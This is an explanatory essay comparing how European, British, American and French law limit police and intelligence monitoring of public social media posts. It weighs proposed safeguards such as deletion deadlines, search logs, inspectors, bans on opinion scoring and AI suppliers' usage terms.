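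Data that reveals political opinions, religion or ethnic origin gets extra protection. Police may process it only when this is strictly necessary and one of three further conditions applies. One condition is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data, which covers many political posts, but the police must still show strict necessity. A post can also reveal the politics of someone who has not made anything public, such as a friend in the author's photograph of a march.

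In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the strict necessity test to a Bulgarian law under which police took fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone formally accused of certain intentional crimes. It ruled that police could not do this systematically without checking whether they strictly needed the data in each case. If that applies to people accused of crimes, it is hard to see how a police force could lawfully store the political posts of everyone who used a hashtag.

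Authorities do not always comply with the law. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec's *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* describes a French police database of past criminal cases that held more than 24 million files in 2022, 8 million of them anonymised. In October 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over the database. The ministries had not taken every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and 511 requests from people to see their records were still pending at the end of 2023. CNIL gave the ministries until 31 October 2026 to comply. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec have ties to La Quadrature du Net, a group that often takes the French state to court, but CNIL made these findings.

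### The AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from assessing their character. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as their behaviour, interests or movements. The Act's preamble mentions predictions based on nationality, number of children, debts or type of car.

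The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use software to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, as long as the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A posted death threat could be such a fact, but a high score for "extremist" language probably would not be. An EU police force would probably break the ban if it relied only on a tool like QinetiQ's tracker, which estimates from people's statements how close they are to terrorism.

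The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet. An agency can still save a photograph from a post as evidence.

Police tools that fall outside the bans may still count as "high-risk". This category includes software that helps police assess how likely someone is to offend, or that profiles people during an investigation. Suppliers will have to test such systems for accuracy and design them for human oversight, and police forces will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force can use a risk-scoring tool that falls just outside the ban, even if the high-risk requirements haven't been met.

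### The national security exclusion

Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The Law Enforcement Directive therefore does not cover intelligence services' national security work, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So an intelligence service can use a scoring tool that the Act forbids the police to use. If it lends the tool to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies.

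There is a reasonable case for some national security exclusion. An intelligence service can't tell a foreign agent what data it holds on him, and governments would not have agreed to EU supervision of their intelligence services. But the exclusion depends on the purpose the government declares, and governments have described very different things as threats to national security. In Slovakia, for example, Fico's government presented an NGO's email as part of a coup plot.

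The exclusion also has limits. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand over users' data in bulk, even for national security. A state that copies public posts directly gives no such order, so the ruling does little to protect the people who wrote them. The Convention still applies, because it has no exclusion for national security and requires states to justify each interference.

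In practice, people may find it difficult to learn whether they have anything to challenge. In France, anyone who wants to know what information a security file holds about them has to ask CNIL, and a current or former senior judge checks the file. According to FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, if the authority holding the file objects to disclosure, the person learns only that CNIL has made the necessary checks.

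### British authorisations

Britain has left the EU but still applies the Convention through its Human Rights Act. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 adds a system of permissions for "directed surveillance". Surveillance is "directed" if officials carry it out covertly for a specific investigation, it is likely to reveal private information about someone, and it does not involve watching people inside their homes or cars. A senior officer can authorise it for their own police force, usually for three months, if it is necessary and proportionate. Local councils also need a court's approval.

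Under the Home Office's code of practice, an officer who looks at a social media page once to see whether it is relevant is unlikely to need authorisation. An officer who keeps going back to build up a picture of somebody's life probably does need it, even if every post is public. One who befriends a suspect under a false name may need a separate authorisation, like the one police need for an informant.

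These rules suit targeted monitoring, where officers can assess a known person. A program that collects every post containing a certain word does not target anyone in particular, so a police force can argue that it has no specific investigation to authorise. The Convention would still apply, but no senior officer would have had to consider the collection beforehand.

Britain's intelligence agencies have separate rules for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of data on many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. Since 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have needed a warrant to keep and search one. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The agencies complained that this applied even to material that any company could download. In 2023 David Anderson, a lawyer who had reviewed the country's terrorism laws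 for the government, supported less strict rules.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created separate rules for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". The head of an intelligence agency, or someone acting for the head, can authorise these without a minister's approval. A judicial commissioner must approve either the particular dataset or a whole category. Once a category is approved, the agency can add datasets to it without going back to the commissioner. Those deciding whether a dataset qualifies must consider, among other things, what kind of data it contains, whether people made it public themselves and how widely known it already is.

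Privacy International objected that people do not give up their privacy by posting in public, particularly when an agency combines their posts with millions of others. The objection is weak for an archive of encyclopaedia articles, the sort of material that supporters of the change had in mind, but much stronger for scraped social media, because years of posts can reveal someone's religion, health and friends. Under the 2024 test, it matters that people published the posts themselves, whereas the Swedish judgment treated public information as part of private life once the police had filed it. A British commissioner who approved a large category of social media posts might therefore approve something that the Strasbourg court would later reject.

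Privacy International concluded in its November 2026 research that British agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" because governments keep exempting them from general rules. This criticism is fair for rules specific to AI, but it understates the importance of the commissioners and of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that can examine secret files. People can complain to the tribunal without proving that anyone watched them, although they may have to show that their circumstances put them at risk of being watched.

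### Why the Fourth Amendment offers little protection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mostly asked whether the government invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Katz*, the Supreme Court also said that the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, which clearly includes public posts. Even posts shared only with friends may lose protection. In 2012 a federal judge in New York allowed prosecutors to use a suspected gang member's Facebook posts because one of his Facebook friends had shown them to investigators.

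The US Supreme Court has been more protective of data that phones generate automatically. In 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone location records, partly because people do not really choose to share them. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), where police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had demanded location data from Google. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) explains that the Court held this was a search, even though it covered only a limited time and the data came from a technology company. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the search had been reasonable.

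This could help the student with the spray cans if police wanted Google to tell them whose phone had been near four painted walls. It does not protect the photographs of the walls, which the student chose to publish. Agencies can still argue that buying similar data from a broker is different, because the police in *Chatrie* demanded the data.

### What the First Amendment and the Privacy Act add

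The First Amendment does not stop officials from reading what people say, but mainly limits what they do next. They may not punish people for protected speech or threaten them into silence, and they usually may not treat one political opinion worse than another. The amendment protects exaggeration but not true threats. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. An agency can investigate a remark like that, but a court may well find the remark legal.

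The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed soon after the Watergate scandal, comes closest to the European approach because it limits which records federal agencies may keep. A federal agency may not keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or that person expressly authorises it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

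The law enforcement exception is wide, and courts disagree about how long it covers a record. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency could keep a record that had been relevant when it was collected. Under that rule, a post that an agent once had reason to save could stay in the database for decades. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), an appeals court in California ruled that an agency needs a law enforcement reason to keep a record as well as to create it, and told the FBI to delete a memo about an anti-war website. This resembles the Strasbourg court's approach to old files.

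The Act also binds only federal agencies and protects only citizens and permanent residents, as the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) notes. In that document, ICE added data from social media tools to the records it keeps on searches and arrests. The Act's limit on records of speech does not protect foreign students and temporary workers, whose posts the government now checks most closely. Citizens of some allied countries have a much narrower right to see and correct certain records.

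Local police must follow local rules, which can be stricter. Memphis was sued partly because its police used a fake Facebook profile to befriend activists. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the police had broken a 1978 agreement not to gather political intelligence.

### The difficulty of suing

American courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) made standing hard to establish for people who object to surveillance. The US Army had been collecting information on political activists, much of it from newspapers and public meetings, and storing it in a computer. The activists said that knowing about the programme discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this discouragement did not give them standing without a specific harm or the threat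 of one.

Nygren also had no evidence that his file had affected his political activity, but he won at the European Court of Human Rights. In the United States, a court would probably have dismissed his case without considering whether the police had a good reason to keep the file.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and campaigners who believed that the National Security Agency was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Such rules sensibly keep judges from supervising every programme that somebody dislikes. But the people with the best claims against a secret programme are unlikely to know that they have them.

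A Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 may make some cases easier. An anti-abortion charity had challenged a state's subpoena for information about its donors. The Court ruled unanimously that the subpoena had already injured the charity by discouraging donors, although no court had enforced it, according to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The ruling helps people who know that the government has asked a platform for their names, but it does less for people whose posts an agency has copied without their knowledge.

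### The suit over visa holders' speech

Three unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025 over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. The government replied that the unions had combined separate actions by different agencies into one imaginary programme, and that they had no standing because they relied on surveys and anonymous members, none of whom faced a credible and imminent threat. The unions' answer, which EFF (2026) published, listed several injuries beyond fear, including demands that people disclose their accounts and the loss of speech that other members had a right to hear. In May 2026, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026), the unions told the judge that a recent Supreme Court decision supported them. This was almost certainly the decision in the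 charity's case.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the suit continue. EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026) quotes his finding that the threat of immigration penalties would "deter a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. That threat distinguishes the case from *Laird* (1972), in which the activists feared that the army knew about them. The unions' members fear losing the right to live in the country, and the government has publicly revoked other people's visas over their speech.

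EFF, which represents the unions, calls the ruling a victory, but it is a limited one. At this stage a judge assumes that the plausible factual claims in a complaint are true. The unions still have to prove that the programme exists in the form they describe and that it is unconstitutional.

Two other courts have ruled against immigration penalties for speech, but neither decided whether the government may read and store noncitizens' posts. In September 2025, after a trial in Boston, a federal judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. In July 2026, a court in Washington suspended a policy that threatened foreign researchers with immigration penalties for their work on social media platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*.

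### The suit over ICE's critics

The four anonymous users who sued in November over "Investigation 18" are in a better position than most people who challenge surveillance, because they know prosecutors have sought their identities. They want to represent everyone in the same situation. According to the Associated Press, they are asking the court to stop what they call a "bad-faith investigation".

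They chose that phrase for good reason. Courts normally presume that a grand jury is acting properly and give it wide powers to demand evidence. But when the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that journalists had to testify before grand juries, it added that an investigation conducted in bad faith would raise different First Amendment questions. The users therefore have to show that prosecutors are targeting critics rather than investigating crimes.

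The student who swore at ICE has a stronger case than the user who wrote "Burn ICE to the ground", because prosecutors can say they had to investigate the second post as a possible threat. Grand jury secrecy also makes it hard for the users to learn what prosecutors were thinking. The judge will not hear arguments until January.

### One protest under three systems

Suppose an agency stores every public post that mentions a march against rent rises, and its software scores each author's risk of violence.

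If Slovak police did this, storing the posts would in itself interfere with the private lives of the people who wrote them. The police could probably justify looking for threats in the days before the march, if a clear law allowed it. They would struggle to justify keeping the posts of thousands of peaceful tenants afterwards, because of the Catt judgment and the directive's strict necessity rule. The AI Act would forbid them to predict from a profile alone who will turn violent, though they could investigate someone who had posted a threat. If the Slovak intelligence service ran the same software purely for national security, the directive and the AI Act would no longer apply, and only Slovak law and the Convention would protect the tenants.

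British police would face the same human rights test. They would probably need a directed surveillance authorisation to follow the march's organiser from day to day, but might argue that they could collect everyone's posts without one. MI5 could try to treat the collection as a dataset with a low expectation of privacy. A commissioner ought to be sceptical because the posts reveal political opinions, although the tenants published them.

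In the United States, the FBI could collect the posts without a warrant. The Privacy Act would allow it to keep records on citizens only if the records were relevant to authorised law enforcement. A file on someone who had threatened to burn down an estate agent's office would therefore be legal, but one on someone who had only complained about the rent should be illegal. To challenge the file, that person would have to discover it and then find a court willing to hear the case. A foreign student who had posted the same complaint could not use that part of the Privacy Act, and would probably need to show a credible threat to their visa before a judge would consider a First Amendment claim.

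## Which safeguards would work?

A court might rule that the police should have deleted peaceful tenants' posts, but the tenants would probably wait years for the judgment. Rules that apply while analysts are working can protect people much sooner. Each of the usual proposals addresses a different failure.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An agency looking for "disruptions" watches lawful critics | A narrow purpose, set by law |
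| Staff start monitoring somebody without a good reason | Approval beforehand from outside the team |
| Software sorts people by their politics | A ban on inferring political views |
| A new government inherits files on its opponents | Limits on collection, and deadlines for deletion |
| Nobody can establish what analysts searched for | A log of every search |
| Managers overlook or hide rule-breaking | Inspection by an independent body |
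| Most alerts are false and the public doesn't know | Published accuracy tests |
| A wrong record harms somebody | Notice, and a way to get the record corrected |
| A programme continues for years without helping | An expiry date |

Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on social media monitoring. The best evidence comes from other kinds of surveillance.

### Purpose and approval

A law could limit an agency to finding threats of violence. A post saying that agents are parked outside a school would then be outside its remit. Someone would still have to enforce the limit. The US postal inspectors' authority depended on a connection to the mail, but their analysts searched for "protest" anyway. The mail requirement did give the inspector general a clear standard for finding that they had exceeded their authority.

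Prior authorisation requires analysts to get permission from an outsider, ideally a judge, before they follow a named person or add a search term. Critics often call this a rubber stamp. The US court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its presiding judge replied that the court had required substantive changes to 24% of applications over three months in 2013. Officials may also drop weak requests before a judge sees them, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the check is useless.

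Approval also has to end. New York's police need time-limited permission to investigate political activity. In 2016 the department's inspector general found that more than half of the investigations reviewed had continued after the permission ran out. Monitoring software could prevent this by blocking searches for a person once the approval lapses.

A ban on inferring political views is harder to enforce. An agency can remove the label "left-wing" from its software and still score people for "hostility to the government", which would produce a similar list of people. Inspectors could test for this with pairs of posts that make the same joke or threat about politicians from different parties. If the software consistently scores one party's critics as more dangerous, its scores depend on politics even if none of its labels mention it.

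### Deleting records

Suppose software wrongly flags 100,000 people a year, as in the earlier example of a country with 10 million users. If the agency keeps their records for five years, it will hold about 500,000 files on harmless people, compared with about 8,200 if it deletes them after 30 days. Deletion is the best protection against a later government, which can change the rules for using a database but cannot search deleted records.

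The usual objection to deleting records is that one may later turn out to matter. Britain's DNA database provides some evidence on this. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that Britain could not keep the profiles of everyone it had arrested but never convicted, the government removed more than 1.7 million profiles. In the following years, over 60% of new profiles from crime scenes still matched somebody in the database. The database therefore remained useful, but police were adding new profiles throughout, so the match rate doesn't prove that no useful matches were lost.

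### Logs and inspectors

After ruling against the Memphis police in 2018, the judge ordered them to keep a list of the terms they used to search social media and to file it with the court every three months. An inspector with such a list can see whether officers are searching for "bomb" or for the name of a local activist. In Boston, by contrast, the public did not learn that police had searched for #MuslimLivesMatter until the ACLU obtained records, two years after the police had stopped using Geofeedia.

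The FBI's experience suggests that having to give reasons changes behaviour. Its staff can search for Americans in communications that the National Security Agency has collected by targeting foreigners. Reviews found that they had searched for 133 people connected with the protests of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. From 2021 the FBI made staff opt in to searching this material, write down a reason before reading the results, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. One hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the first figure, but the fall is still large without it.

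Inspectors can check a search log by reading a random sample of its entries. If 2% of searches are improper, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated misuse, but it will usually miss an officer who looks up a former partner once.

Inspection also depends on what the agency lets inspectors see. By 2016 MI5 knew of serious problems with how it stored and deleted intercepted data, but it did not properly inform its independent overseer until 2019. Meanwhile, commissioners approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had been holding data unlawfully since late 2014. Inspectors need to log in to the system themselves, because an agency's account of its compliance may be wrong.

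Oversight bodies need protection from the government they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had earlier tested the claims about 54 disrupted plots. That left the board without enough members to open new investigations.

### Testing the software

An agency could publish how often its software is wrong in each language it monitors, while keeping the test posts secret so that attackers can't learn from them. To measure missed threats, testers could add fake ones to the incoming posts and count how many reach an analyst. In similar tests at American airports in 2015, undercover testers got fake explosives or weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

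Test results may need to be published, because an agency can have a reason to ignore them and publication lets outsiders object. British police chiefs learned in 2024 that software they used to match photographs of suspects was biased, and raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible lead fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change. Published tests later showed that, at one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong match 5.5% of the time for Black people and 0.04% for white people.

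### Notice, correction and expiry

Telling suspects that officers are reading their posts could ruin an investigation. For phone tapping, German law generally requires the state to notify people afterwards, once doing so will no longer endanger the investigation. An agency could give the same notice to anyone it had monitored by name. Notice is impractical for bulk monitoring, because the agency would have to write to 100,000 harmless people, many of whom it could identify only by investigating them further.

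A complaint is useful only if whoever handles it can see the file and order a correction. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. The government fought her lawsuit, partly on grounds of secrecy, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until 2014. An independent official with access to the file could have settled the matter much sooner.

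Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2015 the US Congress replaced the bulk collection of telephone records with a narrower programme that would end unless Congress renewed it. Over four years the new programme cost about $100 million and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The National Security Agency shut it down in 2019, and Congress let its legal authority lapse in 2020. But Congress renewed the law behind the FBI's searches in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date makes legislators vote on whether to keep a programme, but they can vote sensibly only if somebody has measured what it achieved.

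### How France limits Viginum

France combined several of these safeguards when it set up Viginum, its unit against foreign influence campaigns, through two decrees in July and December 2021. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, and Brillant explained the rules to members of parliament in a closed hearing in April 2026, the transcript of which is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026). To count as foreign digital interference, a campaign has to meet four conditions:

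- It spreads claims that are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- Somebody spreads them deliberately and on a massive scale by technical means.
- They harm France's fundamental interests.
- The campaign comes from abroad.

Roche called the last condition fundamental, because it guards against mass surveillance of what French people tell each other about themselves. Viginum also uses only open sources and has none of the powers of an intelligence service. CNIL, the data protection authority, gives an opinion on the decree that governs Viginum. An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court, follows the unit's work and reports on it publicly.

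In early 2026 the government merged the two decrees and loosened some of the limits. Viginum could previously collect data only from platforms with more than 5 million unique visitors a month. The government removed this threshold because some campaigns start on very small platforms. It also allowed Viginum to keep data slightly longer. CNIL had to agree to the new decree. In return, the ethics committee gained more power to supervise daily work, including data collection, and now publishes an opinion on the unit's annual report.

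The change is reasonable for catching campaigns early, but it replaced a firm limit that anyone could check (whether a platform had 5 million visitors) with supervision that depends on the committee's time and determination. People on a small forum may also expect fewer strangers to read what they write.

Viginum often can't know at the start whether a campaign is foreign. Brillant told the hearing that his staff can connect an operation to a known group within six hours, but that identifying a new group sometimes takes two and a half months. Until then, they may be studying the accounts of French citizens. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan reports that Viginum has documented 259 cases of manipulation since 2021 and linked 174 of them to foreign interference, which leaves 85, about a third, with no established link. Some of those may also have been foreign, but a strict deadline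 for deleting data on unresolved cases would protect people involved in the ones that weren't.

The condition about inaccurate claims is also weaker than it sounds. Brillant estimates that about 80% of operations use true information to manipulate, and only 20% invent something. Viginum must therefore rely mostly on the word "misleading", which is open to dispute in politics. This makes the requirement of foreign origin even more important.

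During the 2026 municipal elections, officials published a bulletin every Friday, even when they had found nothing. A fixed schedule makes it harder to hold back an awkward finding or release one when it suits a minister. But Roche, a government appointee, chaired the group that handled these cases. He told the hearing it was still undecided whether to keep this arrangement for the 2027 presidential election or use a more independent body.

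Nobody appears to have published evidence that Viginum keeps files on ordinary critics of the government. That is encouraging, though such files usually come to light only through leaks or lawsuits. The rules are fairly easy to change, because a government can amend a decree without a vote in parliament. JORF's *Decree No 2025-856* (2025) made such a change for PEReN, a state centre that helps regulators study digital platforms. It extended the centre's automated collection of public data from experiments to public research, and in one clause changed "They shall inform" to "They may inform". Such changes at Viginum require CNIL's agreement, which is a real obstacle, but putting the rules in a statute would create a stronger one.

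### Pressure to look inward

French politicians have repeatedly considered extending monitoring beyond foreign interference. In mid-2025 the interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, had his staff work on a "Viginum of the interior", according to Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026), but the ministry never created it. The headline of the English edition suggests that the unit could have helped to limit riots, so it would probably have watched French accounts. There is a case for that, since false rumours helped to start the British riots of 2024. But the interior minister also commands the police, and Retailleau is now a presidential candidate.

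In July 2026 a Senate report by Laurent Lafon, Agnès Evren and Sylvie Robert raised the idea of "interior interference". Serraf (2026), in *« Ingérences intérieures »*, asked whether opposing the government now counted as destabilising the country. Epelboin (2026), in *Délit “d’ingérence intérieure”*, called the concept vague and warned of a system for policing opinions. Both descriptions come from opponents, and the proposals are not law. But the concept does remove the clearest boundary, the condition that interference be foreign. A tenants' association that asks its members to post at seven o'clock is coordinating to influence politics, and without that condition officials would have to decide whether its claims about rents were misleading.

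The government's own bill, presented on 22 July 2026, also reaches beyond foreign campaigns. According to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said it would enable the state to stop false or misleading content quickly. Under the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), a judge could order platforms to stop the spread of manifestly inaccurate or misleading claims if somebody spreads them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. Outside elections, the claims would also have to threaten serious and imminent harm to interests such as national security or the working of the institutions. For election campaigns, the bill would extend an existing procedure from national elections to all political elections.

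Neither kind of order requires a foreign link, despite the bill's title. Such a link affects only the punishment. The maximum prison sentence for using false news to divert votes or discourage voting would rise from one year to three, and to six if the offender acted for a foreign interest.

The best reason for leaving out the foreign condition is that identifying a new operator can take two and a half months, so a judge who had to wait for proof of origin could do nothing before the vote. The bill also has real protections. A judge decides, the parties can appeal, and France's Constitutional Council has ruled that a claim must be objectively false, which excludes opinion, parody and simple exaggeration. Judges have applied this strictly. In 2019 two left-wing politicians used the existing procedure against a tweet by the interior minister claiming that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital.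 The court refused to order its removal because the claim, though exaggerated, had some connection to real events.

The way the government plans to measure success is more worrying. The study attached to the bill sets a target of more court-ordered removals. A rise could mean judges are stopping more manipulation or removing more legitimate speech. Counting successful appeals as well would help tell the two apart.

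The bill does not change Viginum's mandate, so it does not itself authorise more monitoring. But prosecutors who want an order against a domestic campaign will need evidence about domestic accounts, and may ask why Viginum can't supply it. In October the Senate adopted a government amendment that would let officials block social media content when calls for violence and looting are circulating. *« Dérive autoritaire »* (Clavier, 2026) reports that the left called it a drift towards authoritarianism. Blocking by officials is faster than going to court, but it removes the judge, who is the main protection in the bill on interference.

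### Should some monitoring be illegal?

All the safeguards so far allow the state to monitor and try to control how it does so, but others would ban part of the practice. In *Stop the Chill* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress bar federally funded law enforcement agencies from buying or using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The group distinguishes this from following a suspect's public posts, arguing that population-wide scoring flags people for their viewpoints and not for anything they have done.

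A simple calculation supports the proposal. Suppose 2 million of a country's 10 million users write negative posts about an agency, and all 100 people planning attacks are among them. Even in this unrealistically favourable case, only one critic in 20,000 is planning an attack. Searching only the critics leaves the agency with a fifth as many users to check, but it also gives the agency a list of 2 million people who have criticised it.

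The ban would cover ICE's count of negative references and most local police forces. It would probably not cover the State Department's checks on students, because consular officers are not law enforcement. Its wording would also cause disputes, because an agency could call its tool "threat detection" or argue that the people who used a hashtag are not a whole population.

Police can also get around a ban on a technology by asking others to use it for them. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post found in 2024 that officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A good law would therefore cover results from contractors and other agencies.

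Similar proposals exist for other technology. Common Dreams' *Tlaib Unveils Bill to Ban Federal Funding for Flock Cameras* (2026) describes a bill by Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic congresswoman, to stop federal funding for dragnet surveillance systems, including the licence plate cameras sold by the company Flock. Ludwig's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Republicans have a competing bill, so members of both parties want to restrict such systems.

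Defenders of the capability reasonably reply that software measuring the growing anger before the attack on the US Capitol could have helped the police decide how many officers to send, without a warrant or anyone's name. If the law forbids this analysis, officers will either miss the warning or search posts by hand and read more of what innocent people wrote. Companies can legally run the same analysis to sell trainers, so it seems odd to deny it only to the people responsible for public safety.

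The need to plan for crowds is a strong argument for counting posts but a weak one for scoring people, since police need only a total, a place and a date. A law could let agencies compile totals that contain no names and search for explicit threats, but forbid them to score identifiable people's opinions. Agencies would lose very little, since nobody has shown that such scores help to find attackers.

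Some critics of monitoring call for better safeguards rather than a ban. The Brennan Center's *Social Media* (2019) does so, although it says there is little evidence that monitoring works. A state could combine the two approaches, because a ban on scoring opinions would still allow searches for threats, and those searches would need logs and inspectors.

### Limits set by AI companies

Agencies increasingly depend on models made by private companies, which can set conditions on how the models are used. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to predict crimes from profiling alone and require the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies,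 and that the refusals had annoyed the White House.

The dispute grew much larger in 2026. Anthropic, which had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, would not let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

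Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei was right, since American law also lets agencies collect public posts without a warrant. A government that promises to obey the law can therefore still do a great deal of monitoring.

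Anthropic refused to give way by the department's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using its products in their work for the department. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

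OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. After criticism, it added a clause stating that the department would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. A supplier can therefore obtain a written limit that goes beyond the law. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument, and the clause covers only Americans. Anthropic, too, said it supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Neither company's restrictions on domestic surveillance would protect a Slovak whose posts an American agency reads.

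### Can a contract replace a law?

A contract can work faster than a law, because a company can refuse a customer immediately, while a legislature may take years to act. A contract may also survive a change of government, since a new minister can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone.

However, the people whose posts an agency collects are not parties to the contract. They usually can't read it or sue when somebody breaks it, and the agency and supplier can change it without telling them. The supplier may not know about a breach, especially if the agency runs the model on a classified network. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, but only after journalists reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

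An agency can also change supplier, as the Defense Department did, or download a model and run it on its own computers. The Chinese monitoring tool that OpenAI described in February 2025 appeared to run partly on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Sorting posts by topic or sentiment doesn't require the best model, so a refusal by the leading companies would be a small obstacle.

Suppliers' terms are useful as an extra check, mainly because voters learn what their government has asked for when a supplier publicly refuses. They are a poor substitute for a law that binds every agency whatever software it uses. A government that wants lasting limits could put them in statute and require each contract to repeat them and to give independent inspectors the right to examine how the agency uses the model.

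### Getting warnings with less surveillance

Relatives, classmates and colleagues have often been the first to notice a planned attack, and a tip line lets them report it without the state reading everybody's posts. In 2017 the public sent British counter-terrorism police about 31,000 reports, and the police judged more than 6,600 of them (about 21%) useful. In the earlier example of bulk monitoring, about 0.1% of the people flagged were attackers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a useful report need not concern an attacker and the police judged usefulness themselves. But people who know the suspect have usually ruled out jokes and song lyrics before they make a report.

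Tip lines can also uncover other problems. Students in North Carolina sent about 18,000 tips to an anonymous school reporting system between 2019 and 2023, and around a tenth involved firearms. But people can make malicious or prejudiced reports, and somebody has to act on the good ones. The FBI failed to do so before the Parkland shooting. Before buying software to generate more alerts, an agency with a limited budget should probably make sure it can answer every serious tip within hours.

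Platforms could also report threats. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety, but it does not make them search for such information. The police then receive a few posts, each with a reason for suspicion, and the rest stay with the company that already holds them.

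Any duty on companies to report threats should cover only specific and credible ones, and regulators should publish how many reports proved useful. A company that can be fined for missing a threat but not for making a needless report will report almost anything. American companies must report child abuse images that they find, and a national clearing house received about 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at Stanford found that many of the reports lacked the information police needed, and that officers struggled to decide which were urgent. OpenAI's failure to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting is a reason for a duty to report threats, but if a company forwarded every violent conversation, police could miss the next serious warning.

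Independent researchers can do much of what a state unit does against influence campaigns, without the power to put anyone on a watch list. They can publish findings about the governing party without a minister's permission. But they depend on platforms for data and on donors for money, and politicians can make their work difficult. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied election rumours, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. A government that prefers this approach could pay for research through an independent science fund, with grants lasting longer than one parliament, and enforce existing EU rules on researchers' access to platform data.
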